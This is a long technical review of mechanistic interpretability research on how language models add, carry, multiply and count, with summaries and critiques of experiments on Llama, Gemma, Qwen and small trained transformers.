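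## Whether the same addition mechanism serves different contexts

Whether a model adds with small rules, lookup features or circles, its method could count as a general procedure. That depends on four properties:

1. *Coverage*: the mechanism gives the right answer for every input within its usual range.
2. *Extension*: it also works beyond the range that training covered.
3. *Reuse*: it serves different contexts, such as sums, dates and word problems.
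4. *Fixed combination*: its parts work together in the same way, whatever the numbers.

An addition mechanism can work for numbers of any length, apply in different contexts, or produce complete answers without doing all three. A memorized table of one-digit sums gives complete answers to those problems but can't answer 12+7. The method taught in school works for numbers of any length, but a pupil who knows it may not recognize that a question about dates requires addition. A rule for finding the last digit could help with sums, dates and prices without producing a complete answer.

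Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that a language model's answers come from mechanisms that run in parallel and vary in reliability, and that competing signals can override a sound mechanism. A model may therefore contain a general procedure for addition and still get many sums wrong, which is a reason to judge the mechanism separately from the model.

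### Months, weekdays and hours

The best evidence of reuse comes from questions such as "What month is six months after August?". Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle, so it could find the answer by going halfway around from August to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that it adds ordinary numbers instead:

1. Attention brings the six, and then August as the number 8, to the last token.
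2. The MLP in layer 18 adds 8 and 6 on several circles at once. The circle with period 10 gives a last digit of 4, and the one with period 20 separates 14 from 4 and 24.
3. Later layers turn 14 into February.

A model could work out which month is eight months after June by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and converting that to February, or by moving around a circle of twelve months without ever computing 14. To test whether the model computes 14, the researchers took the part of its state that encodes the sum in "6+8=" and inserted it into questions about months. The model then tended to answer February, whichever month question it was given. Across many sums, such swaps produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers month questions correctly on its own.

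The reverse swap, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, made the model answer 14 or sometimes 114. These swaps produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never made the model name a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums also produced different numbers. For example, questions whose answer was March produced 3 or 15.

Learned swaps can create effects of their own, but that is less of a concern here because the researchers learned the directions separately for each task and never trained them to make the model answer a question about months with 14.

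The researchers also intervened on the 28 neurons in layer 18 that they had identified for addition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Questions about months, weekdays and hours were limited to steps of at most one full cycle.

| Task | Normal | 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in that MLP set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
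| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

The same few neurons thus account for most of this layer's contribution in all four tasks. Accuracy stays well above chance without them, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

The account is least clear for weekdays. Swaps between weekdays and sums worked only if the researchers assumed that Monday was 5, but another experiment worked best with Monday as 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

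Goodfire's companion article, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, suggests that models reuse the addition mechanism because having a limited number of parameters makes training favor using the same ones for related tasks.

### The year of a journal volume

Anthropic's researchers found a less obvious case of reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which helps the model compute 36 + 59, was also active in a list of academic references, when the model was about to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the model could get the year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959.

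The attribution graph for this prediction included features for journals founded around 1960, features for journals founded in years ending in 0, and several features from the graph for simple sums. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature affected the output mainly indirectly, through later features for the sum, as it would in ordinary addition.

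The model can also use an addition feature for an intermediate step. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4+5 raised the score of 9 but also contributed to the correct answer, 27.

These examples show that the model can use the same mechanism in very different texts, but not how often it does, because the researchers found the reference list by looking through texts in which the feature was active. The examples also don't show how the model recognizes that a reference calls for addition, or how it identifies which numbers to add.

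### Symbols, code and words

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tests reuse more systematically, with the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. Llama 3 8B got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems.

For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons from layer 16 onward by their effect on the answer at the last token. The three lists overlapped most when they included the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Longer lists overlapped less, which suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons and that each also uses neurons specific to it.

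The researchers then kept only the shared neurons in these layers and set the others to their average values. For addition and subtraction, the correct answer ranked almost as high as in the full model when the shared set was drawn from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing the shared neurons quickly hurt performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

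Another experiment used problems that the model solved in code or words but failed in symbols. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that most failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from using a different circuit.

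That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The successful run has already computed the answer, and many of the copied neurons promote it directly. The experiment shows that the answer takes a form that works in both formats, but it leaves open many explanations for the failed run. A more informative test would copy only the codes for the two operands and check whether the failed run's own neurons then produce the right answer.

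Writing the numbers as words makes a much larger difference. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on problems such as 44+22 and on the same problems in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they estimated which 1% of MLP neurons did most to make a model favor its answer over the one it gave when plus and minus were swapped. These neurons form the circuit for that format. The overlap in the table is the number of neurons in both the digit circuit and the word circuit, divided by the number in either.

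| Format | Median accuracy (%) | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4 | – |
| English words | 36.4 | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9 | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8 | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit also belong to the other. That overlap is small, but random selection would give only about 0.005. Models with more overlap did better in English (a correlation of 0.75) and in Spanish (0.58). Models almost never solved a problem when the digit circuit contributed little, and solved problems more often, but not reliably, when it contributed a lot.

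The overlap is low partly because the models gave wrong answers. The researchers located each circuit using the answers a model actually gave, so the Italian circuits are mostly those that produced wrong answers. The form-invariance study selected neurons using only correct answers, which would tend to make its circuits more alike.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found more agreement between digits and number words. They studied connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks in five models, so two formats could share connections and still use different neurons within each block. Calculating 2*1+3 and calculating "two times one plus three" produced similar circuits. Spelling out the same expression without calculating it produced a different circuit, so the circuit depends on the task, not just the input. Arithmetic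 circuits also had little in common with those for grammatical tasks such as choosing between "is" and "are", so the parts that arithmetic circuits share are unlikely to be components the models need for all text.

### Text and images

All formats of a problem lead to the same answer, so the components used in late layers might overlap across formats only because they prepare the same output. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Gemma4-12B, which accepts text and images. The model can reach 52 from 17+35 or 91−39, with either problem given as text or as a picture. For each of these four combinations of operation and format, the researchers learned 22 directions in layer 43 of 48 that they could swap to change the answer.

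Directions learned for addition worked well for subtraction in the same medium, and vice versa, with an average of 77.3% of the effect of the target operation's own directions. Directions for the same operation had only 53.2% of the effect when transferred between text and images. A rotation and a single change of scale raised this to 91.4% on problems not used to fit them. The model thus arranges numbers in much the same way for text and images, but partly along different directions.

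Gemma writes one digit at a time, and nine directions are enough to distinguish the ten digits. The researchers separated those nine from the other 13 directions and found that the 13 still encoded the whole number. For example, if they replace 52 with 57 in only those 13 directions, the model still writes 5 first but then tends to write 7. Such swaps redirected the second digit in 77.6% of cases, so the shared arrangement does more than prepare the next token.

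This is evidence that the contexts share a way of representing results, but not that they share an addition mechanism. Layer 43 is near the end of the model, so two separate calculations could have produced results in the same form by then.

### Shared neurons and shared computation

The same objection applies to overlapping neurons. A neuron that favors even numbers could help the model add, multiply or simply copy an even number from the prompt. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure whether two formats engage the same neurons but cannot infer what those neurons compute.

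The best way to test whether two contexts share an addition mechanism is to move a part from one to the other and predict the exact result. Overlap alone would not predict that the state for 6+8 gives February, or that a "9 plus 9" feature gives 1998. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, individual neurons also behave alike across tasks. For example, neuron 8,409 responds similarly to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June, the sixth month.

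Even these neurons don't receive their inputs in the same way for every kind of addition. A neuron's activity in Llama is the product of two factors. When the question is about months, weekdays or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the number of steps. In plain addition, both factors of every neuron depend on both operands.

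The evidence is more mixed for the neurons shared across problems written in symbols, code and words. For addition, their rule types agreed across all three formats in 53.9% of cases, compared with 5.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Agreement was only 20 to 25% for the other operations.

Little overlap between two circuits also does not show that they use different mechanisms. Kisako and colleagues note that a few shared connections can produce much of a circuit's effect.

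### How general the mechanism is

Llama's adder is the best example of a reused mechanism, but the model does not use it equally well in every context. Llama answered 81% of month questions correctly in the standard wording but only 19% when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth. The evidence for this mechanism also comes from only one model. In Juan and colleagues' experiments, the directions that best matched circles accounted for 84% of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma.

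Llama gets the addition right more often than the final answer. With steps of up to 24 months, it answered correctly every time the month's number plus the step was at most 12, as in three months after June (6 + 3), but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. If the model were using a true circle of months, crossing from December to January would make no difference. Many errors came after the addition. For questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, inserting its internal state into an ordinary addition problem still revealed the correct total (here 30) in 63% of cases.

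The parts of the adder combine in a regular way, with each group of neurons supplying the position on one circle. The researchers did not work out how Llama then converts 14 into February. Llama does poorly on direct questions such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?", so it seems not to use a general method for remainders.

None of these experiments shows that the mechanism extends to sums unlike those in training. The sums tested are small enough for similar ones to be common in training text, and the adder's design suggests a limit. It places numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and 14 and 114 occupy the same position on all of them. This fits the stray answers of 114. Llama correctly adds numbers up to 100 in 97% of cases, including cases where the total is above 100, so another signal must supply the hundreds digit. Longer numbers would need more signals, or a way to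 apply the same step to successive groups of digits.

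## Carrying, and why multi-digit multiplication is hard to learn

People add from right to left because each column can pass a carry to the column on its left. A language model writes from left to right, so it has to produce the first digit before writing the digits to its right, even though carries from those columns can change it. For example, 347+652 is 999, but 347+653 is 1000, so adding 1 to the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer.

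Let s_k be the sum of the digits in column k, counting from 0 at the units. The answer's digit c_k and the carry r_k that the column passes on are then

c_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) mod 10
r_k = floor((s_k + r_(k−1)) / 10),

where "floor" means rounding down and no carry enters the units column. When a model adds two numbers, the carry is always 0 or 1. A column that sums to 8 or less never passes on a carry, and one that sums to 10 or more always does. A column that sums to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one. To get the leading digit right, a model must therefore look to the right until it finds a column that doesn't sum to 9. In 347+653, it has to look all the way to the units.

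### How far pretrained models look ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that pretrained models look only one column ahead. This is enough for 147+293, because the tens digits sum to 13 and the first digit must be 4. In 147+255, the tens digits sum to 9, so a model that ignores the units can't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, were tested on five kinds of sums, with 100 sums of each kind. The table gives the percentage of sums for which each model got the first digit right.

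| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens do not sum to 9 | 231+124 | 100 | 100 |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236+125 | 100 | 99 |
| Tens sum to more than 9 | 252+163 | 100 | 99 |
| Tens sum to 9, carry from the units | 246+155 | 77 | 81 |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256+142 | 71 | 86 |

Nearly all the errors occur where the proposal predicts them. This weakness would only slightly lower scores on a benchmark of random sums, because only a tenth of random digit pairs sum to 9. On random three-digit sums, Mistral got the first digit right 94.6% of the time and Gemma 97.1%.

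However, the models did much better than guessing on the hard sums. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that looking one column ahead and guessing when unsure would get 97.4% of random sums right, close to the real scores. But their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when 9 is the most common. With realistic frequencies, the strategy would get about 95% right. Mistral scored 97.5% and Gemma 98.0% with one solved example in the prompt, so the models probably get some information from the units column.

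A noisy estimate of the carry, like the one Wen and colleagues described in Qwen3-4B, would produce this pattern. Their carry potential for the hundreds column of 147+255 is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, barely above 1, the threshold for a carry. For 149+259 it is 0.9 + 0.18 = 1.08, which leaves more room for error. A model using this estimate would make more errors when the tens digits sum to 9 but would still do better than chance.

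While Mistral and Gemma were predicting the first digit of the answer, probes could identify its units digit with less than 24% accuracy (chance is about 10%). Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the units. This is weak evidence, because to get the first digit right a model needs only the carry from the units column, not the digit left there.

Adding more numbers makes one-column lookahead less reliable. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, and 9 of the 37 possible column sums leave it uncertain. Accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the proposal predicts, but further than predicted for sums of 8 to 11 numbers. Without a solved example, Mistral got the whole answer right for 93% of sums of two numbers, 42% of sums of four and 20% of sums of five.

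Llama 3 8B writes three digits as one token, and it got at least 99% of every kind of three-digit sum right. But a six-digit answer takes two tokens, and the problem returns at the boundary between them. In 111,382+111,634=223,016, the hundreds digits sum to 9, and a carry from the tens raises this to 10, which carries 1 into the thousands. On sums like this, accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply. Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

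### A small model that resolves long chains

The transformer architecture does not impose this limit on numbers of moderate length. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers and write the leading digit of the answer first. They trained four models on six-digit addition, each with two layers of three attention heads, and tested each on a million sums. Three made no errors and the fourth made two. A one-layer model for five-digit sums made 12,621 errors per million.

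From the models' internals, the researchers derived an exact method that works from left to right. It gives each column one of three labels: 1 if the column certainly carries, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and U (uncertain) if it sums to 9. It then combines the labels of neighboring columns, starting from the left:

combine(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise.

In 347+653, the labels are U, U and 1, which combine to 1, so the answer starts with a carried 1. In 347+652, the units also sum to 9, but nothing can carry into them, so their label is 0. The labels U, U and 0 combine to 0, so the answer has only three digits.

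Quirke and colleagues tested this account with activation patching in four models. When they changed only the carry that decides a chain, only the answer digit it should affect changed. In a five-digit model, they kept the 48 of 152 components they had matched to steps of the method and replaced the rest with their averages. The model kept 94% of its accuracy. When they kept 48 random components instead, it lost all of its accuracy.

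The match is not perfect, because the written method works out every carry by the time it reaches the equals sign, while the models work out chains of carries later, as they write each digit. The researchers also could not show that any single attention head selects the column that determines a chain's outcome.

An earlier study, Kruthoff's *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (2024), found a similar division of labor in two-layer models that output all three digits of a sum at once. The first layer adds the digits in each column, and the second determines where a carry is needed and adds it. When Kruthoff removed the last MLP, digits that needed no carry stayed mostly correct, but at least 86% of those that needed one were exactly 1 too low.

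Training data probably explains much of the difference from pretrained models. Long carry chains are rare in random sums, and the longest kind occurs in about three of every 10,000 sums of ten-digit numbers. Quirke and colleagues therefore used difficult cases, including such chains, for 60% of their training data. Ordinary text gives a model much less training in resolving them. The small models also do only arithmetic, and the researchers do not claim that large language models add in the same way.

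### From addition to multiplication

Long multiplication uses the same two equations with a different column sum. If a_i and b_j are the digits of the two numbers, again counting from 0 at the units, then

s_k = the sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k.

For 23×47, the digits are a₀ = 3, a₁ = 2, b₀ = 7 and b₁ = 4.

| k | Products | s_k | Carry in | Running sum | Digit c_k | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
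| 0 | 3×7 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3×4 + 2×7 | 26 | 2 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 2×4 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 1081. The *running sum*, s_k + r_(k−1), contains everything later columns need. Its last digit goes into the answer, and the rest is the carry.

Carries are harder to predict in multiplication than in addition because they can be much larger than 1. When both numbers have four digits, a carry can be as large as 35. The thousands digit of the answer also depends on ten products of single digits, four in its own column and six in the columns to its right.

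### Why ordinary training fails on four-digit products

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared models that learned to multiply two four-digit numbers with models that did not. They wrote every number with its units digit first, so the models never had to write a digit before the digits that determine the carry into it, but ordinary training still failed.

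The paper's main model has two layers with four attention heads each. After ordinary training on 80,800 problems and their answers, it got only about 1% of products right, even among the problems it was trained on. It got 81% of individual digits right but never learned the middle ones, c₃ to c₆. Extending training from 13 to 60 passes through the data made no difference, and a model with 12 layers did no better.

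The same two-layer architecture reached 100% on new problems when trained with a method called *implicit chain-of-thought*. At first, each training example included written working, which for 12×34 would be 48 (from 12×4), 360 (from 12×30) and the running total of 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and its answer remained. The trained model therefore answers without writing out any working.

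Bai and colleagues propose that this model stores pairs of digits and retrieves them later. At each token position, attention heads in the first layer mostly bring together one digit from each number, and the residual stream at that position keeps information about the pair. Heads in the second layer then collect the pairs needed for the next digit of the answer.

To write c₂, for example, the model needs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus three products from lower places for the carry. It stores the digit pair for a₂b₀ at the position of b₀, and the pairs for a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ at the position of b₂. It stores two of the pairs for the carry, a₁b₀ and a₀b₁, at the position of c₀, the first digit it wrote. Two heads in the second layer read from these positions when the model predicts c₂. The researchers are unsure how the model gets the last product, a₀b₀, which has little influence on c₂.

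This account relies mainly on attention patterns averaged over 1,000 problems, which show where information could travel. A first-layer head outputs a weighted average of the codes for two digits. That identifies the pair as 3 and 7 but does not give their product, 21, and the researchers did not trace the later step that would multiply them.

The researchers have better evidence that the successful model uses the right inputs. They changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful model, the lower digits of the two numbers influenced the middle digits of the product, as they should, but many of these effects were missing in the failed model. A linear probe also estimated the running sum much more accurately in the successful model.

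The running sum therefore seemed to be what the failed model lacked. To test this, Bai and colleagues trained a new two-layer model without any written working but added a second objective:

loss = L + λ × average of (z_k − (s_k + r_(k−1)))².

L is the usual loss for predicting the answer, λ sets the weight of the added term, and z_k is a linear readout's estimate of the running sum, taken from a second-layer head. The average covers all eight digits and two heads. This model reached 99% accuracy.

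The result is strong evidence that the original failure came from training, not the size of the network. But the added objective gives the model the correct running sum for every digit, so it is another way of teaching intermediate steps. The result doesn't show how a model could learn those steps from answers alone.

Changing only the format can let a model learn multi-digit multiplication. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer model on a million four-digit products, with the leading digit first and no intermediate values. With a space between digits, three runs reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy. Without spaces, the single run reached 1%. The researchers suggest that each space gives the model a position used only to prepare the next digit. They have not ruled out other explanations, such as the extra computation that additional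 tokens allow.

The model with spaces also holds information about the carry that it uses to produce the answer. Satariyan and colleagues took its state at the space before the thousands digit and replaced it with the state from another problem with a different carry and, nearly always, the same column sum. When they made this swap after the fifth of the six layers, the model produced the digit implied by the other carry in 84% of cases. The swapped state could contain either the carry or the running sum, since the two differ only by the column sum.

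### Whether the layout creates the difficulty

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to *long-range dependencies*, where a digit of the product depends on input digits far away in the sequence. Wei (2026) disagrees in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the dependencies come from writing the problem as a one-dimensional sequence and processing it in a fixed number of layers. A child doing long multiplication on paper works with only a few neighboring digits at a time.

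Wei arranges the digit products in a grid. For 23×47, the grid would contain 21, 12, 14 and 8, with 12 and 14 on the same diagonal because they belong to the same column of the answer. He uses binary numbers, so every cell starts as 0 or 1. Each cell's update depends only on the cell and its immediate neighbors. At each step, all values move one cell diagonally toward the edge of the grid, where they add up. An edge cell with value v keeps v mod 2 and passes floor(v/2) to the next cell as a carry.

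A network with only 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. Wei then applied it repeatedly to longer numbers, with about one step per bit. It got every test product right for numbers up to 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits. He tested 50 pairs of numbers at each of the longer lengths.

The experiments are consistent with each other. In any layout, a digit of the product depends on all the digit products in its own column and the columns to its right. In Wei's grid, this information still crosses the whole distance, but it moves one cell at a time over thousands of steps, which he does not count as a long-range dependency. A two-layer transformer has to gather the same information in far fewer steps, and Bai's experiments are about how it learns to do this.

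The two papers also measure success differently. Bai's successful models solve new problems of the length they were trained on, while Wei's network also solves much longer ones. Wei accepts that transformers can learn multiplication at a fixed length, and Bai and colleagues report no tests on longer numbers.

Researchers disagree about the cause, and neither layout nor distance explains all the results. Bai's successful models and Satariyan's model with spaces all read one-dimensional sequences, so a one-dimensional layout does not prevent learning at a fixed length. A grid is also not enough for a transformer to handle longer problems. Wei trained small transformers on the same grids, and they learned the single step perfectly, but when he applied them repeatedly, their accuracy fell to 0% beyond the training lengths. He argues that layout and architecture are inseparable, but this makes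 it impossible to say how much the layout contributes.

Unlike an ordinary language model, Wei's network also received the digit products in its grid and was trained on the correct result of every step. Bai's models likewise succeeded once training included intermediate values. Training Wei's network only on final products would help separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the step-by-step training.

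### What transformers can represent, learn and do in practice

"Transformers can't multiply" can mean that no transformer can represent a procedure for multiplication, that models do not learn one through ordinary training, or that the models people use give wrong answers. These claims need different evidence.

The claim about representation is false for four-digit numbers, since Bai's two-layer models get 99 to 100% of products right. A model's failure to learn multiplication in training is poor evidence for the claim. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer model with about 10.6 million parameters wrote correct digit products but scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, because it then had to add as many as nine terms without writing any subtotals. The paper attributes this to a lack of depth. But Satariyan's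 model, which also has six layers and is less than half the size, combines 16 digit products without writing down any of them. A fixed number of layers may still limit direct answers when numbers can be arbitrarily long, but none of these experiments can establish that.

Training on answers alone fails under some conditions, but not all. Bai's and Satariyan's groups both got about 1% accuracy with digits written in the usual compact way, even though Satariyan's used over ten times as many examples. Adding spaces between the digits was enough to change the outcome. Bai and colleagues also cite a 2-billion-parameter model that leveled off at 95% after fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that scaling does not help.

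A deployed model's ability to multiply depends on how long the numbers are and whether it is allowed to write out its working. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most of the models tested get more than 90% of three-digit products right when answering directly, but frontier models can't multiply five-digit numbers this way. No direct-answer figures appear to be available for models released since the paper came out in July 2026.

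The limit is much higher when models write out their working. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test that sanand0 began in 2025 and updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, on seven products each asked five times. The largest product is 987,654,321×123,456,789, which no model solved in May 2025. However, the test is small, and a product with such regular digits may well appear in training text.

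Some deployed systems can also run code. In *AI-rithmetic*, only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution stayed accurate on sums of up to 100 digits. The same model without code execution did not, so a system's score on long arithmetic may reflect the program it runs rather than what its network can calculate.

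## Counting letters, tokens and list items

Counting only requires adding one to a total for each matching item, without carries or a multiplication table. Yet language models that add long numbers correctly can miscount a dozen words. A model can miscount because it never forms the right number (a failure of *representation*) or because it forms the right number but answers with another (a failure of *output*). The obstacles differ for letters, tokens and list items.

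A model asked "How many r's are in strawberry?" receives the word as tokens rather than individual letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) points out that GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into "str", "aw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model must have learned how each piece is spelled. In a list that repeats "apple" ten times, each item is a separate token, but attention can't tell the items apart by their content. The items are easy to tell apart if they are ten different words, and the model then only has to keep the total.

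### Letters inside tokens

Datta and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered 1, while Llama models gave each of the three answers about equally often, whatever the word. Versions trained to follow instructions scored slightly higher, at around 40%, and the larger models made the same errors as the smaller ones.

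Probes recovered letter counts much more accurately than the models stated them. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on the early layers predicted how often a letter occurs in a single token with over 90% accuracy. They predicted the count for the whole word with over 80% accuracy at the word's last token. Accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count but fail to output it.

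The probes worked on tokens and words outside their training data, which is good evidence that the models encode much about how tokens are spelled. It is weaker evidence that the models count the letters in a word, because a linear probe can add up separate codes for several tokens even if the model never does.

To find where the answer goes wrong, the researchers used the logit lens on prompts that the models answered incorrectly and tracked the probability of the wrong answer minus that of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last MLP, 9 in the last layer's attention and 8 in the last MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all of the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. The researchers interpret these late components as suppressing the right answer.

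However, the gap also grows if a component raises the wrong answer without lowering the right one, and it is close to zero in earlier layers whenever the state favors no number. The measurement therefore shows where a model settles on its wrong answer, but not whether the right answer was ahead earlier. Patching gives some direct support for suppression, since one attention head in Qwen's last layer consistently worked against the right answer.

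Rabe and colleagues tested whether missing spelling information causes some letter-counting errors. They trained two models of about 800 million parameters on the same text, and gave one the spelling of each token along with its usual embedding. That model's accuracy on letter counting was 27.4%, compared with 12.6% for the other. Missing spelling information is therefore an obstacle for models of this size, but the model given spellings still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong.

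Leading models now answer the strawberry question correctly, but in November 2025 Rabe and colleagues needed only a few attempts to find variants that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini got wrong, including made-up words and "strawberry" with an extra r. They also report signs that developers trained recent models on the original question. If so, a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model can count letters. Explicit written reasoning, rather than scale or fine-tuning, seems to make letter counts reliable, according to two studies cited in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026). Letter-counting error rates do not appear to be available for the strongest models of late 2026.

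### Repeated words

*Transformers need glasses!* (2024) explains mathematically why identical items are difficult. Attention takes a weighted average of the vectors at earlier positions. In a sequence of n₀ zeros and n₁ ones, with no information about position, the share of attention on the ones is

n₁w₁ / (n₀w₀ + n₁w₁),

where w₀ and w₁ are the weights that attention gives to a single zero and a single one. Doubling both n₀ and n₁ leaves the share unchanged, so the average reflects the ratio of ones to zeros but not how many there are.

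Real models have information about position and a marker at the start of the text, so they can recover the number of items, but less precisely as the number grows. For example, if attention is spread evenly over the marker and the items, adding an eleventh item lowers the marker's share from 1/11 to 1/12, but adding a 101st lowers it only from 1/101 to 1/102.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times, separated by spaces. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 answered correctly. In Llama 3.2 1B, a linear probe on the last token accounted for over 99% of the variation in the number of repeats (R² > 0.99) at every layer after the embedding. The logit lens showed that the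 model favored 12 before the MLP in layer 14 and 8 after it. In all three failing models, an MLP at 85 to 93% of the network's depth set the wrong answer. Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the correct count and that this MLP overwrites it.

The probe may have read the length of the prompt rather than the count. Venkatesh trained it on 13 prompts, one for each number of repeats from 3 to 15. Every additional "apple" makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe that read only the length would do just as well.

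The other experiments on Llama 3.2 1B also fit poorly with the conclusion that the MLP overwrites a correct count, although they clearly show that it affects the answer. The state entering layer 14 favored 12 at every list length tested from 7 to 15, so the MLP replaced one fixed number with another. Removing the MLP's output never corrected a wrong answer, and for lists of 12 and 15 words it changed the answer from 8 to 16.

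The evidence is stronger for Llama 3.2 3B. Venkatesh replaced the output of its late MLP with that MLP's average output on lists of distinct words. The model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples. These answers rise with the length of the list, so some useful information reaches the output without going through that MLP. However, the substituted average may itself pull answers toward 11, the model's answer for ten distinct words. Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars made the model count ten of them correctly.

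Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, separated count from length by asking how many cats appear in a passage and independently varying the number of cats, the number of other animals and the length of the passage. Probes on Qwen3-8B still reached an R² above 0.99, while the model itself gave the right number only 7.2% of the time. The probes' task was easier because their input was the average state at the positions of the cats, which removed the need to locate them.

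Garcia attributes the errors to a mismatch between the direction that encodes the count and the vectors that the model uses to score the digit tokens. The direction is almost perpendicular to these vectors, with a cosine of at most 0.032. But random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Even in a model that counts well, the count's direction could easily be nearly perpendicular to the digit vectors before later layers turn the count into an answer.

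His training experiments are more informative. Retraining only the vectors for the nine digits raised accuracy to about 60% when he checked only the next token, but the model got 0% right when it generated text freely. Small changes to the attention weights raised accuracy in free generation to 83% after training on a mix of cats, letters and sums, and to 96% after training on cats alone. If the only problem were converting the count to a digit, retraining their vectors should have been enough. The model also seems to have trouble moving the count to the position where it answers, although the training could instead have taught it a new way to count.

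### Lists of different items

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Some lists contained common words, which are mostly one token each. Others contained random strings of letters and digits, which take about four times as many tokens. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 32B in percent.

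| Number of items | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 100 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 85 | 0 |
| Random strings | 100 | 55 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 90 |

The model miscounts common words mostly when there is an odd number of them. It usually answers 12 for 11 items and 14 for 15. All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, so having more tokens per item does not in itself make counting harder. Random strings may be easier to count because they are more distinctive.

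Errors on the same lists varied by model. Gemma 2 27B, like Qwen, tended to replace odd numbers with even ones, while Llama 3.1 70B undercounted and OLMo 2 32B favored a few mid-range numbers. A problem with the input alone, such as tokenization, would not readily explain these differences. Qwen already favored even numbers before instruction training, and did so more strongly afterward.

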